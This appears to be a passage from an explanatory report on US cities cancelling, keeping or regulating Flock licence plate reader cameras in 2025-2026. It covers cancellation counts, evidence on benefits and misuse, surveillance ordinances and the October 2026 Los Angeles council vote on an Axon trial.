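| EFF | February 2025 to late 2025 | Flock programmes ended, cancelled or rejected | At least 23 |
| Secure Justice | 2021 to August 2026 | Flock terminations, suspensions and non-renewals | 214 |
| Institute for Justice | January 2025 to 22 October 2026 | Cancellations and non-renewals, any vendor | 284 |

The figure of 284 is slightly too high because the list contains Newburgh, New York, and Newport, Kentucky, twice each. The list also includes many counties and a few governments that cancelled before any camera was installed, so it is not a count of cities. A fair estimate for late October 2026 is about 280 local governments, nearly all of which had used Flock or were about to. That is less than 6 per cent of the number of agencies that Michigan Public reported as Flock customers in February.

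Departures became much more common in the summer, with Secure Justice recording 90 in August 2026 alone. State governments caused some of the later ones. On 28 August the governor of Texas stopped state agencies from paying for Flock cameras, and on 31 August Florida's transport department barred plate readers from state highways, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026). A county that leaves because the state revoked its permits is not exercising control through its contract.

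The usual reason given in the Institute for Justice's list is that residents objected, and very few entries mention a contract term. The listed reasons are not always reliable, however. The entry for Hopkinton, Massachusetts, gives "community pushback", but the town announced that a legal review had found the contract unlawful under state law (HCAM's *Town of Hopkinton Terminates Contract with Flock Safety*). Both may be true, since residents' objections often prompt a legal review.

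Cancelling also makes the cameras less useful to the governments that keep them. Richmond, Virginia, decided not to renew because the tool was "less useful" after other governments had left, according to the Institute for Justice. But one city's decision doesn't keep its residents out of the network. Asheville, North Carolina, cancelled its contract, yet other municipalities' cameras remain within the city limits.

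Flock has changed its product for its remaining customers. Besides shortening the retention period, it now requires officers to enter a case code before searching stored data, Fortune reports. This is the best evidence so far that public buyers can change what an AI vendor offers all its customers. But it took many cancellations, protests and action by several states, and no single city seems to have won these changes through negotiation.

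### The case for keeping the cameras

Flock says its cameras helped close about a million police investigations and find about 10,000 missing people in a year, according to Fortune. If even a small part of that is right, cities that stop using Flock lose a real benefit. A plate alert can lead police to an abducted child within the hour, and no other tool that a small police department can afford does this as well.

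The figure for investigations is hard to use, though, because an officer who searches the database in a burglary case may count the cameras as having helped even if a fingerprint would have solved it anyway. Measuring the effect would require comparing the share of solved cases before and after a city installed cameras, or between similar cities with and without them. Neither number seems to be based on an independent evaluation of this kind. Some police departments saw little benefit. Salida, Colorado, left over a lack of results, and the sheriff of Bland County, Virginia, mentioned a low recovery rate for stolen cars.

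The best independent evidence on errors comes from Los Angeles. According to The Record, a city inspector general found that in two months the police had investigated 161 car owners whose vehicles Flock had wrongly flagged as stolen. Without the number of correct alerts, one can't calculate an error rate. But 161 in two months is a lot, because police sometimes hold innocent drivers at gunpoint after a wrong alert. A city would also need to know why each alert was wrong, because Flock could fix software that misreads plates, but only the police can remove a recovered car from the stolen car list.

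Supporters also point to the audit log, which records who searched and for what stated reason. Reviews of the log have exposed abuse. Chandler, Arizona, dropped its contract after an audit revealed misuse, and an "abnormal pattern of searches" led the sheriff of St. Charles County, Missouri, to do the same. But the log deters officers only if they expect someone to read it. Fortune reports that a Washington Post investigation found more than 50 officers accused of misusing plate readers, in some cases to follow former partners. The new case codes will help if Flock's software checks them against real cases; otherwise, an officer can make up a number.

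The Institute for Justice lists over 140 cases of licence plate reader misuse, and its lawyers doubt that supervisors' approval or log reviews will prevent more. The lawyers want police to get a warrant before any search (Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (2026)). Requiring a warrant seems right for a search of where one person drove over several weeks, but excessive for an alert about a car stolen ten minutes ago.

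Sharing settings are the other main safeguard, and some cities are satisfied with them. Police in Springfield, Illinois, kept Flock after the state audit and say they do not share plate data with federal agencies. Dunwoody, Georgia, also kept its cameras and relies on negotiation, oversight and transparency, according to the Mayors Innovation Project's *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (2026). Cities that keep the cameras need to check the logs as well as the settings, because good rules on paper were not enough in Evanston or Mountain View.

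### Surveillance ordinances

Around two dozen American cities and counties have passed ordinances that take the decision to buy surveillance technology away from the police. Before buying or using it, the police must publish a policy on who may use it, for what purposes, and with whom they will share the data. They usually must also report on its cost and its effects on residents' rights. The council then votes in public, in many places after an advisory board has reviewed the proposal. The police report on the technology's use every year.

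San Diego passed its ordinance in 2022 because an earlier purchase had not received this kind of scrutiny. In 2016 the city bought thousands of smart streetlights, mainly to save energy and count traffic. The streetlights contained cameras, and most residents learned of the cameras only after the police began using the footage in investigations.

The first big test came in 2023, when the police proposed 500 streetlight cameras with plate readers. The council approved them against the advice of the city's Privacy Advisory Board. Oakland's council similarly approved a Flock contract against its privacy commission's advice in December 2025, but it added limits on sharing.

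San Diego's council later changed its mind and voted unanimously in November 2026 to shut off its Flock cameras, according to DeFlock The USA's *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026), a page from a campaign against the cameras. The ordinance probably made that vote easier, because the council already had the power to decide and annual reports to discuss. But the vote came after more than three years and during a national backlash, so the ordinance doesn't fully explain it.

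Nobody seems to have counted how often councils under these laws refuse or change a purchase. The cases in San Diego and Oakland suggest that they rarely refuse at first but sometimes add conditions. Most of the roughly 280 governments that dropped plate readers have no such ordinance, so a council clearly doesn't need one to say no. The main advantage of an ordinance is that the council considers the cameras before they are installed, whereas councils without one often took up the subject only afterwards. When the council in El Paso, Texas, shut down a 150-camera system in September 2026, it also barred city officials from deploying cameras in future without its approval.

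### The Los Angeles vote of October 2026

Los Angeles is the largest city to have disputed the ownership clause. In July 2026 its police let their Flock contract expire. The Record reports that they objected to terms giving the company ownership of the data. Dean Gialamas, the department's chief information officer, said more mildly that the city wanted "very clear terms about who owns the data" and what happens to it. He was also seeking more protection for the data, according to Police1's *LAPD allows Flock contract to expire amid talks over terms, privacy protections* (2026).

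On 14 July the Board of Police Commissioners, the civilian body that oversees the department, suspended the use of Flock's cameras pending more oversight and public input (*LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks* (2026)). It also required public input and its own approval for any new plate reader contract. This requirement is a narrow version of a surveillance ordinance, with appointed commissioners deciding instead of the elected council.

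In September the commission approved two contracts with Axon, which already supplied the police. The first would run for ten years, cost $235 million and cover more than 1,600 patrol-car cameras with plate readers, as well as body cameras, Tasers, video storage and software that drafts police reports from body-camera recordings. The second is a free three-month trial of plate readers on streetlights. City officials said the trial did not need the council's approval, according to *LA Council to Consider Review of Police Camera Contracts* (2026). As with free tools in other American cities, the price strongly affected how much review the cameras would get.

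Council member Hugo Soto-Martinez and council president Marqueece Harris-Dawson proposed that the council take over the decision on the trial. After it did, Soto-Martinez asked it to send the agreement back to the commission. He wanted an independent audit of how the police and outside agencies had used plate data, board oversight of external sharing, and tighter limits on how many officers could use the system.

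On 27 October the council voted 9–6 to send the trial back, one vote short of the ten needed, so it went ahead in the west San Fernando Valley. Harris-Dawson voted against sending it back. This was less of a reversal than it looks, because the original motion had described its main aim as informing the public, "not necessarily to veto the action". Traci Park, another opponent, argued that the cameras do not use face recognition or record anyone's immigration status. This is true of most plate readers, but it does not address the dispute, because an agency that already has a person's plate number needs only the car's location.

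John Lee, who supported the trial, asked the commission to audit it before any expansion and to identify everyone with direct or indirect access to the data, according to *Divided Council Approves License Plate-Reader Pilot Program for LA* (2026). Lee's request is close to the first thing Soto-Martinez had wanted, but the audit would come after the cameras had started collecting data, and the commission would be auditing a programme it had approved.

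The vote did not affect the $235 million contract. Police officials have said the Axon contract will be the template for all the department's plate reader vendors, so its terms on access and sharing matter far beyond one valley. The size of the package is also a risk. If Los Angeles later falls out with Axon over plate data, as it did with Flock, the same company will hold its body-camera footage and write the first drafts of its police reports. Before signing, the city should make sure it can cancel the plate readers separately.
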